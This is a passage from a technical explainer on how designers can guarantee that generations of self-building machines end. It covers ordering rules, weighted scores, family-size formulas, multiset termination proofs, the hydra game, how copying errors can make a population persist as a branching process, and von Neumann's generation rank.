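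As with the priority order, the first machine's grades do not limit the length of the line. *Deducibility in the full Lambek calculus with weakening is HAck-complete* (2024) illustrates this with the line (1, 0), (0, k), (0, k − 1), ..., (0, 0), which has k + 2 members for any whole number k. With a ceiling on each generation's grades, there is again a longest line, but the ancestor test may allow a longer one than the priority order. Figueira and colleagues compare the two from (1, 1), under a ceiling that starts at 1 and rises by 2 at each generation. The longest line has 8 machines in the priority order and at least 14 under the ancestor test, because speed can fall to 1 before size jumps to 9.

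If no grade can exceed 9, the ancestor test limits a line to 100 machines with two measures and 1,000 with three. No combination of grades can appear twice, because the later machine would equal its ancestor on every measure and fail the test.

#### Why the test needs a record of the line

In the product and priority orders, inspectors need to compare a new machine only with its builder. Both are strict orders, so a machine lower than its builder is also lower than all its other ancestors. Without that property, inspectors also need the grades of earlier machines. They can shorten the record by deleting any ancestor that is at least as high on every measure as another ancestor, because the lower one rules out every machine that the higher one would. After machines graded (2, 2), (1, 5), (4, 0) and (1, 1), they need to keep only (4, 0) and (1, 1).

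With such a record, the majority rule also guarantees that the generations end. A product that is lower than every ancestor on most measures is lower than each of them on at least one, so Dickson's lemma applies. In the loop of three machines, the third could not build a copy of the first, because the copy would not be lower than the first on any measure.

To prove that a program stops, computer scientists can compare each state with all earlier ones. Ben-Amram, Genaim and Ouaknine (2025), in *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs*, explain that this method divides a proof into smaller ones, roughly one for each cycle in the program. This can be easier than finding a single quantity that falls at every step. Gasarch proves that the method works with Ramsey's theorem, a result about patterns in large networks. He labels every pair of states with a measure that fell between the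 earlier and the later one. If the program ran for ever, the theorem would give an endless series of states in which every pair had the same label, and that measure would fall for ever.

The proof with Ramsey's theorem works for any measures that cannot fall forever, not only whole numbers. The ancestor test fails on continuous scores, because a line of machines can again stay at size 1 while its speed halves at each generation. The test works if each machine must be lower than every ancestor by at least a fixed amount on at least one measure.

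Gasarch adds that if every run of a program ends, there is some well-founded order in which each step goes down, though that order may be contrived. Under the ancestor test, such an order would have to rank whole records instead of individual machines. A machine at (1, 0) may build one at (0, 1) if the builder is the first in its line, but not if one of the builder's ancestors was at (0, 1).

### A weighted sum

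A designer can avoid keeping these records by combining the measures into one number. If size has a weight of 2 and speed a weight of 1, a machine at (3, 4) has a total of 10. If every product must have a lower total than its builder, the line has at most ten steps. The machine may still build one at (0, 9), which is more than twice as fast, because the new machine's total is 9.

Using a weighted total of the measures returns the rule to a single scale. If the grades are whole numbers, every line ends with any positive weights, even if they are not whole numbers, because only finitely many combinations of grades have a total below the first machine's. If the scores are continuous, each generation must lower the total by at least a fixed amount to guarantee an end. The formula for a single scale then limits the number of generations, with the total in place of the score.

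A negative weight can break the guarantee. If the total is size minus speed, machines can stay the same size and get faster forever, and their total will keep falling because it has no lower bound. A weight of zero leaves a measure out of the total, so that measure can rise or fall without affecting the guarantee.

A weighted total can reproduce a priority order if the weights differ enough. If grades on three measures run from 0 to 9, weights of 100, 10 and 1 give the three-digit number that falls at every generation. Turing's factors of 2⁸⁰ and 2⁴⁰ served the same purpose in the integer version of his proof. The weights of 100, 10 and 1 reproduce the order only while the grades stay below 10. A machine at (1, 0, 0) has a total of 100, so it could not build one at (0, 11, 0), which has a total of 110, although the priority order would permit it.

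Large weights also magnify measurement errors. With a weight of 100, an error of 0.1 in a continuous size score changes the total by 10, as much as a full point on the measure with a weight of 10. If inspectors remeasure builders each time, the smallest step in the total must exceed twice the sum of the weighted errors.

The table compares the rules for machines with at least two measures, or at least three for the majority rule. Continuous scores may be any number from 0 upwards, and a rule includes a smallest step only if the table lists one.

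| What the rule requires of a product | Type of score | Does every line end? | Do the first machine's scores limit the line's length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No higher than its builder on any measure and lower on at least one | Whole numbers | Yes | Yes, to as many steps as the scores sum to |
| The same | Continuous | No | No |
| The same, with at least one measure falling by its smallest step | Continuous | Yes | Yes |
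| Lower than its builder in priority order | Whole numbers | Yes | No, unless there is a ceiling on later scores |
| The same | Continuous | No | No |
| Lower than its builder on most measures | Whole numbers or continuous | No | No |
| Lower than its builder on at least one measure | Whole numbers or continuous | No | No |
| Lower than every ancestor on at least one measure | Whole numbers | Yes | No, unless there is a ceiling on later scores |
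| The same | Continuous | No | No |
| A lower weighted sum than its builder, with positive weights | Whole numbers | Yes | Yes |
| The same | Continuous | No | No |
| The same, with a smallest step in the sum | Continuous | Yes | Yes |

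## How many machines a finite hierarchy can produce

A family of machines can be very large even if every line in it must end, because most builders make more than one machine. Its size depends on the length of its lines and on the branching number, which is the number of machines each builder makes.

Suppose every builder makes b machines, and building goes on for L generations after the first machine. Generation 1 has b machines, generation 2 has b² and so on, so the total is

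N = 1 + b + b² + ... + bᴸ.

Multiplying N by b moves every term up one place. Subtracting N from the result leaves only bᴸ⁺¹ − 1, because all the other terms cancel. For any b above 1, dividing by b − 1 gives

N = (bᴸ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1).

If each builder makes ten machines, six generations bring the total to 1,111,111, though no line of descent contains more than seven. If each makes a thousand, three generations bring the total to 1,001,001,001. The four-level factory has enough levels for this, with one foundry making a thousand machine tools, the tools making a million robot arms, and the arms making a billion pumps.

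| Products per builder | 3 generations | 6 generations | 13 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 127 | 16,383 |
| 10 | 1,111 | 1,111,111 | about 11 trillion |
| 1,000 | 1,001,001,001 | about 10¹⁸ | about 10³⁹ |

Most of the machines are in the last generation, which contains about nine tenths of them when b is 10. Removing one level therefore divides the total by about ten. In the table, each product is one level below its builder. Skipping levels makes the total smaller, because the products have fewer generations beneath them.

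A limit on generations can be part of a plan for mass production. Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, considers a microscopic robot arm that copies itself in about 28 hours. Sixty doublings would take 69 days and give about 10¹⁸ arms, enough to make products on a visible scale. No line of descent would contain more than 61 arms. In another of Hall's schedules, the arms double 17 times, and the resulting 131,072 arms then work together on a more complex machine. Hall chose 17 doublings because that number finishes the job soonest.

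### Two models from 1980

In 1980, two NASA engineers studied factories that would copy themselves before turning to useful production. After von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980), in *Self-replicating systems*, had outlined several ways for such a population to grow, Darbro and von Tiesenhausen (1983), in *Sequences Generated by Self-Replicating Systems*, compared three schedules in which each factory makes two copies:

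- If each factory makes both copies at once, there are 127 factories after six time intervals.
- If it makes one copy after the other, there are 33.
- If it makes one after the other and no factory may have more than three ancestors, there are 15.

The first two schedules limit the copies per factory but not the number of generations, so the population keeps growing until someone stops it. The third also limits how many ancestors a factory can have, so its total is final. With four copies per factory, that total is 21 if the limit is two ancestors and 85 if it is three. The engineers wanted these limits to protect quality, since each further replication makes a defective copy more likely.

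*Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration* (Valdes and Freitas, 1980) presents the other 1980 model, a hypothetical space probe that builds a factory on the moon of a giant planet. The factory makes daughter probes, and each probe explores one star. The design fixes both the number of daughters and the number of generations, so the total is finite. With ten daughters each over six generations, one launch could explore 1,111,111 stars. Valdes and Freitas found that self-reproducing probes were the best choice for searches of more than a million stars.

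These totals assume that each builder stops after a fixed number of products. Freitas and Merkle compare builders that stop with builders that continue, using machines that make two products per cycle. If each builder makes one pair and stops, there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 machines after two cycles. If the first machine makes another pair in the second cycle, there are 9. If every builder keeps working, the population triples each cycle and reaches 1,594,323 after 13 cycles, compared with 16,383 if builders stop after one pair.

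In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben give a similar figure for a self-replicating factory on the Moon. With two offspring per generation over 13 generations, they calculate a population of about two million. Their formula triples the population at each generation, which assumes that builders stay in service. It then adds up the populations of all 13 generations to get 2,391,483, which counts older machines repeatedly because each population already includes the earlier ones. The correct total is the last population, 1,594,323, which also rounds to two million.

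### Finite totals without a maximum

A designer can prove that the total is finite without knowing b or L, as long as every machine makes finitely many products and every line ends. The proof is the same as for Kőnig's lemma, applied to the machines' family tree. Suppose the first machine had infinitely many descendants. It made only finitely many products, so at least one of them must also have infinitely many descendants. The same must be true of one of that machine's products, and so on. These machines form an endless line, which contradicts the assumption that every line ends.

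The lemma does not limit the total number of machines in advance. Suppose a machine at level 1 makes as many pumps as its owner orders and then shuts down. If the owner orders a million pumps, the family has 1,000,001 machines, and a larger order would produce a larger family. Every possible family is finite, but there is no maximum size. *From a ball game to incompleteness* describes a game with the same property. The player can make it last as long as he or she wishes, but it always ends.

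The lemma also doesn't apply if even one builder works forever, like the arm that never stops assembling pumps. The number of pumps is finite on any given day, but it eventually passes any limit.

### Builders that stay in service

A short hierarchy can slow growth a great deal, even if its builders never stop. Suppose the four-level factory starts with one foundry, and every builder makes one product a day, one level below itself. After t days, the foundry has made t machine tools. The tools have made t(t − 1)/2 arms, because a tool made on day k has had t − k days to build. The arms have made t(t − 1)(t − 2)/6 pumps.

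After thirty days there are 30 tools, 435 arms and 4,060 pumps. Machines that copied themselves every day would number more than a billion by then. After a thousand days the factory has about 166 million pumps, and the number keeps growing roughly as the cube of the time. This growth is polynomial, so any exponential growth eventually overtakes it.

The rule slows growth only once a line of machines reaches the lowest level, so a limit of thirty-six generations would not slow Drexler's replicators in their first ten hours. A hierarchy meant to slow growth should therefore have few levels.

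### Retiring the builder

A designer could ensure that all building ends by retiring each builder once it has made a batch of products. In *Proving Termination with Multiset Orderings*, Dershowitz and Manna (1978) proved a theorem that covers this case, though their subject was computer programs. A multiset is a collection that may contain the same item more than once. If a factory has two machine tools at level 2 and three pumps at level 0, its levels form the multiset 2, 2, 0, 0, 0.

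Removing one or more members from a multiset and adding any finite number of new ones, or none, lowers the multiset if each new member is lower than some removed member. The theorem states that multisets ordered this way cannot descend forever if and only if the levels cannot. Retiring a builder and replacing it with lower machines always lowers the factory's multiset, so in a finite hierarchy this cannot go on forever.

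The number of replacements does not matter as long as it is finite. *The Emptier-Filler Game* (2022) describes a box of numbered balls. One player removes a ball marked 1000, and the other replaces it with 999,999,999 balls marked 999 and almost 889 billion marked 8. If all the balls are marked with natural numbers, the first player must eventually empty the box, whichever balls they remove. Paulson (2022), in *Proving termination with multiset orderings*, recalls telling a doubtful colleague that if apples are greater than oranges, then "one apple is greater than a million oranges".

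Dershowitz and Manna's proof uses a tree that connects each removed member to its replacements. Where a member has no replacement, they add a marker, so that every step enlarges the tree. If the steps went on forever, the tree would be infinite, but each member would still have only finitely many branches. By Kőnig's lemma, the tree would then contain an endless path. The levels would fall forever along that path, which is impossible. *Dershowitz-Manna ordering* documents a computer-checked proof of the theorem.

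If there is a fixed limit on how many replacements each machine can have, the designer can also calculate a limit on the total number of retirements. Suppose each retired machine has fewer than k replacements, and give every machine at level n a value of kⁿ. Dershowitz and Manna note that the total value falls with every retirement. A machine at level n has at most k − 1 replacements, each worth at most kⁿ⁻¹, so together they are worth less than the machine they replace. With up to ten replacements, k is 11, so a machine at level 6 can lead to at most 11⁶ = 1,771,561 retirements. The largest number possible is 1,111,111, one for each machine in the family.

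The theorem does not apply to a builder that stays in service. When an arm at level 1 makes its first pump, the multiset changes from {1} to {1, 0}. After the second pump, it is {1, 0, 0}. The multiset rises with each pump because the arm is still there.

A builder can make several batches and still satisfy the theorem if the number of products it may make is fixed at the start. Inspectors would record its level and the number of products it has left. Suppose a machine tool at level 2 with five products left, written (2, 5), builds a level-1 arm that may make 100 products. The tool is now at (2, 4) and the arm is at (1, 100). Both pairs are lower than (2, 5) in the priority order, which compares levels first. Each act of building therefore replaces one pair with two lower ones, so all building must end. Darbro and von Tiesenhausen kept similar records of how many copies each factory had made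 and how many ancestors it had.

### How long the end can take

Kirby and Paris (1982), in *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic*, described a battle between Hercules and a hydra that must end but may take an extraordinarily long time. The hydra is a tree with a head at the tip of each branch. A head that grows directly from the root does not grow back once cut off (*The hydra game*, 2008).

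When Hercules cuts off any other head, the hydra grows extra copies of the damaged branch. This branch starts one step below where the head was attached and includes everything left above that step. The hydra grows one copy after the first cut, two after the second, and so on. This is like replacing a complex machine with many copies that each lack one part.

Suppose the hydra starts as a single stalk of three segments with one head at the top. After two cuts it has three stalks, each two segments tall. If Hercules cuts the top off all three before he removes the heads left at the root, he needs 20 cuts altogether. If he instead removes the heads at the root after cutting each top, he needs 37, because he cuts the second and third tops later, when cutting a top produces more copies. If the hydra starts with four segments, the number of cuts in the longest possible battle has too many digits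 for anyone to write out.

Kirby and Paris proved that Hercules "cannot help winning", whatever order he chooses, and that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is too weak to prove this. A proof needs a richer scale, such as the ordinals or Dershowitz and Manna's nested multisets, whose members may be multisets. An engineer could therefore prove that a factory will stop building without having a useful estimate of when.

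### Limits on the number of machines

Limiting how many machines each builder makes caps the total number only if the number of generations is also limited. Two copies per factory were enough for exponential growth in the first two NASA schedules.

A limited working life also limits how many products a builder can make. If a machine lasts ten years and makes one product a day, it can make about 3,650. A four-level factory could still produce about 49 billion machines. The limit also depends on nobody repairing the builders, since a repaired machine could go on building indefinitely.

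Scarce materials can limit the number of machines even without a hierarchy. If every machine contains at least a kilogram of some metal, and only a tonne is available, there can never be more than a thousand machines at once. This limit depends on the minimum amount per machine, because if every builder made ten products that each contained a tenth as much metal as the builder, each generation would have ten times as many machines as the last but contain no more metal.

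Ellery and Eiben would control replication by restricting supplies of scarce materials. Their lunar factories need sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon and would come from Earth, and metals such as tungsten and nickel, which would come from a central supply at the lunar south pole. Cutting off either supply would stop further replication. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that withholding salt would not work on Mars, and that central supply points would become bottlenecks as the population grew.

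Lack of space can also slow a population's growth. Freitas and Merkle cite a calculation that identical hexagonal factories, built side by side on flat ground, can double for only about five generations. After that, only the factories at the edge have room to build.

A more direct way to limit the total is to give the first machine a quota to share among its products. Valdes and Freitas divide up stars in much the same way. The first probe divides the fixed number of stars in its region among its daughters, and each daughter divides its share among its own. Suppose a foundry starts with a quota of 10,000, and each new machine uses up one unit and receives part of what remains. However the machines share the quota, they can build at most 10,000 others. Inspectors only need to check that no builder uses or gives away more than it has. The quota also works as a level, because every product starts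 with less than its builder had.

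## What occasional errors do to the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that machines never break the rule, but real machines sometimes will. For example, a controller may misread a counter or pick the wrong plan from its memory, and an arm may then build a foundry. We call such an event a reset, meaning that a machine builds a product whose level is equal to or higher than its own.

A simple model shows how much resets weaken the guarantee. Levels run from L at the top to 0 at the floor. Each product is normally one level below its builder, but with probability p the builder makes a top-level machine by mistake. Mistakes are independent, and a machine built by mistake works as well as any other top-level machine.

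### One product per builder

If each builder makes only one product, a line that starts at the top reaches the floor if its next L products are all correct, which has probability (1 − p)ᴸ. After a mistake, the line is back at the top and has the same chance again. For any p below 1, the probability that the first n descents all fail is (1 − (1 − p)ᴸ)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The line therefore ends with probability 1.

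The line may take a long time to end. If a fraction p of products are mistakes, the line has ((1 − p)⁻ᴸ − 1) / p products on average. When L is 6, that is 6.2 products if 1% are mistakes, 126 if half are, and 1,111,110 if 90% are.

This is a weaker guarantee than before. An endless series of failed descents is conceivable, like an endless run of heads, but its probability is zero. The line also no longer has a maximum length, because any number of descents may fail before one succeeds. The result depends on p staying the same. If the machines deteriorated so that the chance of a complete descent was 1/4 at the first attempt, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, there would be an even chance that the line never ended.

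A program "almost surely" terminates if it stops with probability 1. In *Probabilistic Termination*, Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns give the example of a program that tosses a fair coin on every pass through a loop and subtracts 1 from a number only if the coin lands heads. The number almost surely reaches zero, but no ranking function can prove it, because a ranking function has to fall on every pass and nothing changes when the coin lands tails.

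### Scores that fall on average

The remedy is to require the score to fall only on average. A ranking supermartingale is a score that never drops below 0 and whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount ε at each step until the process stops, though single steps may raise it. Kenyon-Roberts and Ong (2021) state in *Supermartingales, Ranking Functions and Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* that such a process stops with probability 1 and that the expected number of steps is at most the starting score divided by ε. This is the formula for a single scale, with the minimum average fall in place of the smallest step.

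We can show why it holds for machines by adding ε for every generation so far to the score of the latest machine in a line, and stopping the count when the line ends. This total never rises on average, so its expected value is at most the first machine's score, s. Since scores are never negative, ε times the expected number of generations so far is also at most s. This is true however long the line has been running, so its expected length is at most s/ε. If the line had a positive probability of going on forever, its expected length would be infinite, so that probability must be zero.

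Suppose again that the first machine scores 100 and the building threshold is 10. If products score at least 0.5 less than their builders on average, the line should fall below the threshold within 200 generations on average. This bound is 100 divided by 0.5, because the last product may score as low as 0. For example, if each product scores 1 less than its builder with probability 3/4 and 1 more with probability 1/4, building stops at a score of 9, after 182 generations on average.

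If a rise of 1 is as likely as a fall of 1, the line still ends with probability 1, but the expected number of generations is infinite. Kenyon-Roberts and Ong can prove that processes like this end, using a rule that requires a smaller average fall at higher scores. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) also has a looser condition, which covers every program with a ranking supermartingale. Such conditions are easy to get wrong. *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* (2026) found that an earlier rule for continuous scores was unsound because it made the required progress depend on the wrong one of two functions.

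If resets are rare, a machine's level is a ranking supermartingale. Its average fall is smallest at level 1, where it is 1 − pL. With L at 6 and p at 1%, that is 0.94, which limits the expected length to 6/0.94, or about 6.4 products. The true figure is 6.2. Once p exceeds 1/L, the level no longer falls on average from level 1. The line still ends with probability 1, which can be proved by using the expected number of products still to come as the score, since it falls by 1 on average at each generation.

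### Several products per builder

Errors are much more dangerous when each builder makes b products. Starting from one top-level machine, count only the descendants that come from unbroken correct building. Generation k − 1 contains on average bᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ of them. Each makes b products, of which pb are mistakes on average, so generation k contains pbᵏ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ mistaken machines. Adding up generations 1 to L gives

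R = p [b + b²(1 − p) + b³(1 − p)² + ... + bᴸ(1 − p)ᴸ⁻¹].

R is the average number of new top-level machines that each top-level machine leads to before its correct descendants reach the floor. With one product per builder, R equals 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ, which is always below 1. With more than one product per builder, R can exceed 1, so that each top-level machine more than replaces itself on average.

The theory of branching processes gives the probability q that the first machine's family dies out. Let f(s) be the probability that all the new top-level machines' families die out, if each dies out with probability s. Then q = f(q). The value 1 always solves this equation. If R is at most 1, it is the only solution here, so the family dies out with probability 1. If R is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, and q equals that one. Athreya and Ney recall in *T. E. Harris and Branching Processes*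 (2011) that Galton and Watson found the equation in 1874, while studying the survival of British peerage names, but did not notice the smaller solution. In the model, a family that does not die out grows without limit.

The critical error rate is the value of p at which R equals 1. When p is small, the factors of 1 − p are close to 1, so the critical rate is roughly one divided by the number of descendants in an error-free family. With ten products per builder and six generations, a family has 1,111,110 descendants, so the critical rate is about 9 in ten million. With two products per builder and the same number of generations, it is about 0.8%.

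| Products per builder | 3 generations | 6 generations | 13 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 122 | 1 in 16,400 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 11 trillion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10³⁹ |

A population can persist even though any line chosen in advance would end, because there are so many lines that one of them may keep resetting for ever. Suppose builders make two products each, L is 6 and p is 1%, slightly above the critical rate. A line that follows one randomly chosen product of each builder would reach the floor after 6.2 products on average. But R is about 1.2, and the family has a 35% chance of never dying out.

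Starting with more machines makes survival more likely but does not change the critical rate. *A stochastic microscopic model for the dynamics of antigenic variation* (2013) proves the same for a population of two types of cell, which is certain to die out if its mutation probability is at or below a critical value. In the example with two products per builder, if there were ten top-level machines at the start, the chance that all their families died out would be only about 1.4%.

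Errors still enlarge the population when their rate is below the critical rate. One top-level machine leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) top-level machines, including itself. At half the critical rate, that average is two, so the expected total number of machines is about twice what was planned. At 99% of the critical rate, the average is a hundred. A designer who wants to limit the population therefore needs an error rate well below the critical rate. With ten products per builder and six generations, an error rate of one in a billion would leave about 99.9% of families without any errors.

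### How realistic the model is

The model makes the pessimistic assumption that every mistaken product is a top-level machine, although a reset from level 1 to level 2 would do much less harm. It also assumes unlimited materials, so generations that continue "for ever" in the model would in practice end when the materials ran out.

The assumption that mistaken machines work may be even more pessimistic. Freitas and Merkle cite Drexler's view that mechanical replicators are brittle compared with living things, and that building one capable of evolution would be "a distinct and challenging goal". Ellery and Eiben suggest that engineers might design machines that any mutation would disable. If only one mistaken machine in a thousand worked, the critical rate for ten products and six generations would rise from 9 in ten million to about 9 in ten thousand.

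However, brittleness helps only against damaged plans, and a reset may not involve one. If an arm's memory holds an intact plan for a foundry, a single wrong digit in the number that selects the plan could cause the arm to build a fully working foundry.

The model assumes, too optimistically, that a machine built by mistake makes mistakes no more often than any other. An error might produce a machine that always copies itself and passes this fault on. Its descendants would multiply whatever the value of p. *Skeletons of near-critical Bienaymé-Galton-Watson branching processes* (2013) describes this route for populations whose members leave slightly less than one offspring each on average, which can escape extinction only through a mutation to a type that grows. Any nonzero rate of such errors leaves some risk, which increases with the number of machines built. If each act of building had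 a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a self-copying machine, a family of 1,111,111 machines would have about a 0.1% chance of containing one. A thousand such families would have about a 67% chance.

### Reducing the error rate

Error-correcting codes reduce p. The simplest code stores several copies of each bit and takes a majority vote. If each copy is wrong one time in a thousand, a vote among three is wrong about three times in a million, and a vote among five about once in a hundred million. Suppose one bit decides whether an arm builds a pump or a foundry. With ten products per builder and six generations, three copies would leave the error rate above the critical value, while five would bring it well below that value. Ellery and Eiben propose using majority votes for safety-critical functions, such as a counter that limits the number of generations. They suggest five copies of the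 machine's instructions, by analogy with the Space Shuttle's five computers.

Other codes achieve the same protection with less memory. A Hamming code, for example, adds a few check bits to a block of data and can correct any single wrong bit in it. Engineers can also nest one code inside another. Ellery and Eiben note that the resources needed for correction grow only linearly while the error rate falls exponentially. So although each level added to a factory with ten products per builder makes the critical rate ten times lower, it requires only a fixed amount of extra protection.

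Error rates for codes are usually per bit, whereas p is per product. Ellery and Eiben say that spacecraft routinely achieve one error in 10⁹ bits, and that one in 10¹⁵ would be desirable for self-replicating machines. If a plan had a billion bits, about one plan in a million would contain an error even at the lower rate. Few of those errors would cause a reset, but a designer has to estimate how many.

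A checksum also reduces p, by stopping construction instead of repairing the plan. Freitas and Merkle describe a checksum that works as an activation key. If the checksum is wrong, the machine builds nothing more, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. A random error has about a one in four billion chance of getting past a 32-bit checksum. But an intact plan for a foundry has a correct checksum, so the check doesn't catch a controller that selects the wrong plan. To catch that error, the checksum would have to cover the permitted level as well.

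Neither remedy brings the error rate p to zero. Ellery and Eiben concede that codes slow evolution but don't halt it. If the errors are resets like those in the model, reducing p to the critical rate or below is enough, because the population then dies out with probability 1. If the faults are inheritable, a lower error rate only delays the failure of the guarantee.

### Leaving out the instructions

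A designer can instead make sure that no machine holds a plan for its own level or any higher one, as in Lee's nanobot scheme. An arm would carry only the plan for a pump, so its controller could not select a foundry's plan by mistake. This rules out resets through wrong selection, whatever the controller's error rate. Damage could still turn the pump's plan into a plan for something else, but if a foundry's plan differed from it in a thousand particular bits, the chance that random values for those bits would all match the foundry's plan is about 1 in 10³⁰¹.

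The protection is weaker if the levels resemble each other. If one kind of arm differs from a higher-level kind only in a setting for its size, a small error in the plan can produce the higher-level kind instead. In that case, codes and checksums are still necessary.

Freitas and Merkle also discuss machines that store no plans and follow instructions broadcast from outside. Such machines have no stored instructions to mutate, but they will build whatever the broadcast specifies, so the guarantee depends on the transmitter.

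Freitas and Merkle report a warning from Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, that a badly made robot arm might build arms with the same defect, even from a perfect plan. Error-correcting codes cannot detect this defect, because the plan itself contains no errors. Leaving out the plans for higher-level machines would still stop the defective arm from building a foundry.

### Faults that every machine shares

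Some links between errors don't affect the critical rate. If a damaged machine tool makes either all its products correctly or all of them wrongly, R is the same as for independent errors with the same average, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the errors are linked. However, the calculation is valid only if the families of different top-level machines are independent of each other.

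A design fault removes that independence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the controller's software contains a bug that causes a reset in one product out of 20,000, and that without the bug there are no resets. Averaged over both possibilities, the error rate is 5 in ten million. This is below the critical rate for ten products and six generations, so a population with that rate would die out. But no factory would have that rate. If the bug is present, R is about 55 and the population is almost certain to persist, so the designer faces about a 1% chance of runaway growth.

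Codes offer little protection here. Five computers running the same faulty program will all give the same wrong answer, and a checksum calculated from a faulty plan will match that plan. Testing may not reveal the bug either, since 20,000 builds would produce only one reset on average, and a bug triggered by a particular date would cause none before then.

Leaving out the higher plans protects against a shared bug in how controllers select plans. It doesn't protect against a shared fault in which plans are loaded, such as when a manufacturer saves money by loading the same complete library into every machine. Broadcast instructions have a similar weakness, because one wrong message could make every arm in the factory start building foundries at once.

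## Formal theories and simulations of machines that build machines

The levels discussed so far are numbers that a designer assigns and a controller enforces. Von Neumann suggested that even without a rule, machines below some threshold of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. If he was right, ordinary factory equipment already has the safeguard, and designers need the rule only for machines above the threshold.

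The first half of the claim fits everyday experience. For example, a press that stamps spoons is more complicated than a spoon. A builder seems to need both a plan of its product and the tools to carry it out, so it should always contain more than the product.

Von Neumann found a way round this in work that began in the 1940s. The history *From Idea to Reality* dates the first rigorous theory of self-reproducing machines to that decade. Sayama's *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* divides von Neumann's design into three units and a tape of instructions. A constructor builds whatever the tape describes, a copier duplicates the tape, and a controller runs the other two in turn and attaches the duplicate tape to the new machine. If the tape describes these three units, the new machine is a complete copy with its own tape and can reproduce in turn.

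The tape does not need to contain a description of itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explain that the machine both translates its description and copies it. They also show that products can come to differ from their builders if the tape describes a fourth unit, because a change to that part of the tape reappears in later generations. Sayama adds that the design works only if the constructor can build all three of the original units, which is "by no means trivial".

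Menezes and Kabamba (2008), in *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems*, point out that von Neumann defined neither complexity nor degeneracy and did not calculate the threshold. They cite a literature survey that found no value for it published in the following sixty years. Without a definition, his claim cannot guarantee that the lines of simple machines end. If complexity were a continuous score, each product could be simpler than its builder by an ever smaller amount, and the line could continue just below the threshold forever.

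### Generation rank

The generation theory of Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), presented in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, ranks a machine by what it can give rise to rather than by what it contains. Menezes and Kabamba set out its terms. A machine may be a robot, a bacterium or a piece of software. A resource is whatever a machine works on, such as a box of parts. The generation function G links the two, so that y = G(x, r) means machine x produces y from resource r. The outcome y may be another machine or only scrap.

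The theory then defines nested sets of machines. M0 contains all of them. M1 contains the machines that can produce some machine in M0, M2 contains those that can produce some machine in M1, and so on. A machine in M3 can therefore have three generations of descendants.

A machine's generation rank is the number of the last set it belongs to. For example, a machine in M2 but not in M3 has rank 2. If the sets stop shrinking, the rank of the whole system is the number of the first set that equals the next one. The machines in that set also belong to every later set. They have the same rank as the system, called full generation rank.

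Suppose a workshop has five types of machine, and a lathe and a milling machine can build each other.

| Machine | What it can build | Sets it belongs to | Generation rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | Nothing | M0 | 0 |
| Arm | Pump | M0, M1 | 1 |
| Milling machine | Lathe | All | 2 (full) |
| Lathe | Milling machine, arm | All | 2 (full) |
| Foundry | Lathe | All | 2 (full) |

The pump is not in M1 because it builds nothing, and the arm is not in M2 because it builds only pumps. No other machines are removed after that, so M2 equals M3 and the system has rank 2. The foundry has full rank, even though no machine in the workshop can build one, because it can start a line that enters the loop.

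A system with finitely many machines always has finite rank, because each time the set shrinks it loses at least one machine, so the shrinking must stop. But every machine in the final set can build another machine in that set, so a line can continue there forever. With finitely many types, any endless line must return to a type it has already passed through, forming a loop.

One cannot infer anything about the length of a system's lines from its rank without also knowing whether the final set is empty. Suppose the milling machine loses the ability to build lathes. The loop disappears, and no line can contain more than four machines. Yet the system's rank rises from 2 to 4, because all the machines now drop out, which takes four rounds. The lathe's rank stays at 2, even though it could start an endless line before the change and can now start only lines with at most two further generations.

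Von Neumann's threshold becomes the rank of the system. In a finite system, a machine that meets this threshold can build at least one machine of its own rank, while a machine below it can build only machines of lower rank. Suppose a machine of rank 3, below the threshold, could build one of rank 3 or higher. The product would belong to M3, so the builder would belong to M4 and have a rank of at least 4, which contradicts its rank of 3. The loss of rank is also irreversible, so if a lathe builds an arm of lower rank, no descendant of the arm can build a lathe.

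Below the threshold, generation rank is a whole number that falls at every generation and cannot go below 0, as the safeguard requires. But it falls by definition. The rank of such a machine is the length, in generations, of the longest line it can start, and a product's longest line is shorter than its builder's. The rank therefore doesn't explain why the lines end. It also can't be found by inspecting the machine alone. To find the arm's rank, we would have to work out what the arm can build, what those products can build, and so on down to the last generation.

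Menezes and Kabamba show how easily such a calculation can go wrong. They rank the parts of a real robot, built from LEGO Mindstorms kits, that assembles a copy of itself with the help of several assembly stations. Their list has nine "machines", some of them half-finished assemblies. Five drop out in the first round, two stations in the second, and the robot with a gripper attached in the third. Only the prototype robot remains, so they give the threshold as 3.

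However, Menezes and Kabamba's own list of building steps includes one that turns the robot with a gripper back into the prototype, and the table they use to calculate the ranks omits it. With the step restored, the robot with a gripper never drops out, both robots have full rank, and the threshold is 2. Without it, a machine that can start an endless line of descendants appeared to be two generations from the end. Menezes and Kabamba do count the step in a later example, where each robot can produce the other.

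Rank also differs from complexity. Gitik (2018), in *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View*, treats polynomials as machines, each of which builds its own derivative. A line that starts with t³ continues with 3t², 6t, 6 and 0. The derivative of 0 is 0, so the last machine copies itself forever. If these machines are ordered by their highest power of t, they decline steadily, but their rank in generation theory stays the same because every polynomial can build another and so has full rank. The example also shows that a lowest level does not end a line if the machines there can copy themselves, so a floor must be a level at which machines build nothing.

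### A machine that can start lines of every length

A machine that belongs to every set M0, M1, M2 and so on can start a line of descendants of any finite length. If the system is finite, the machine can also start an endless line, but in an infinite system it might not be able to.

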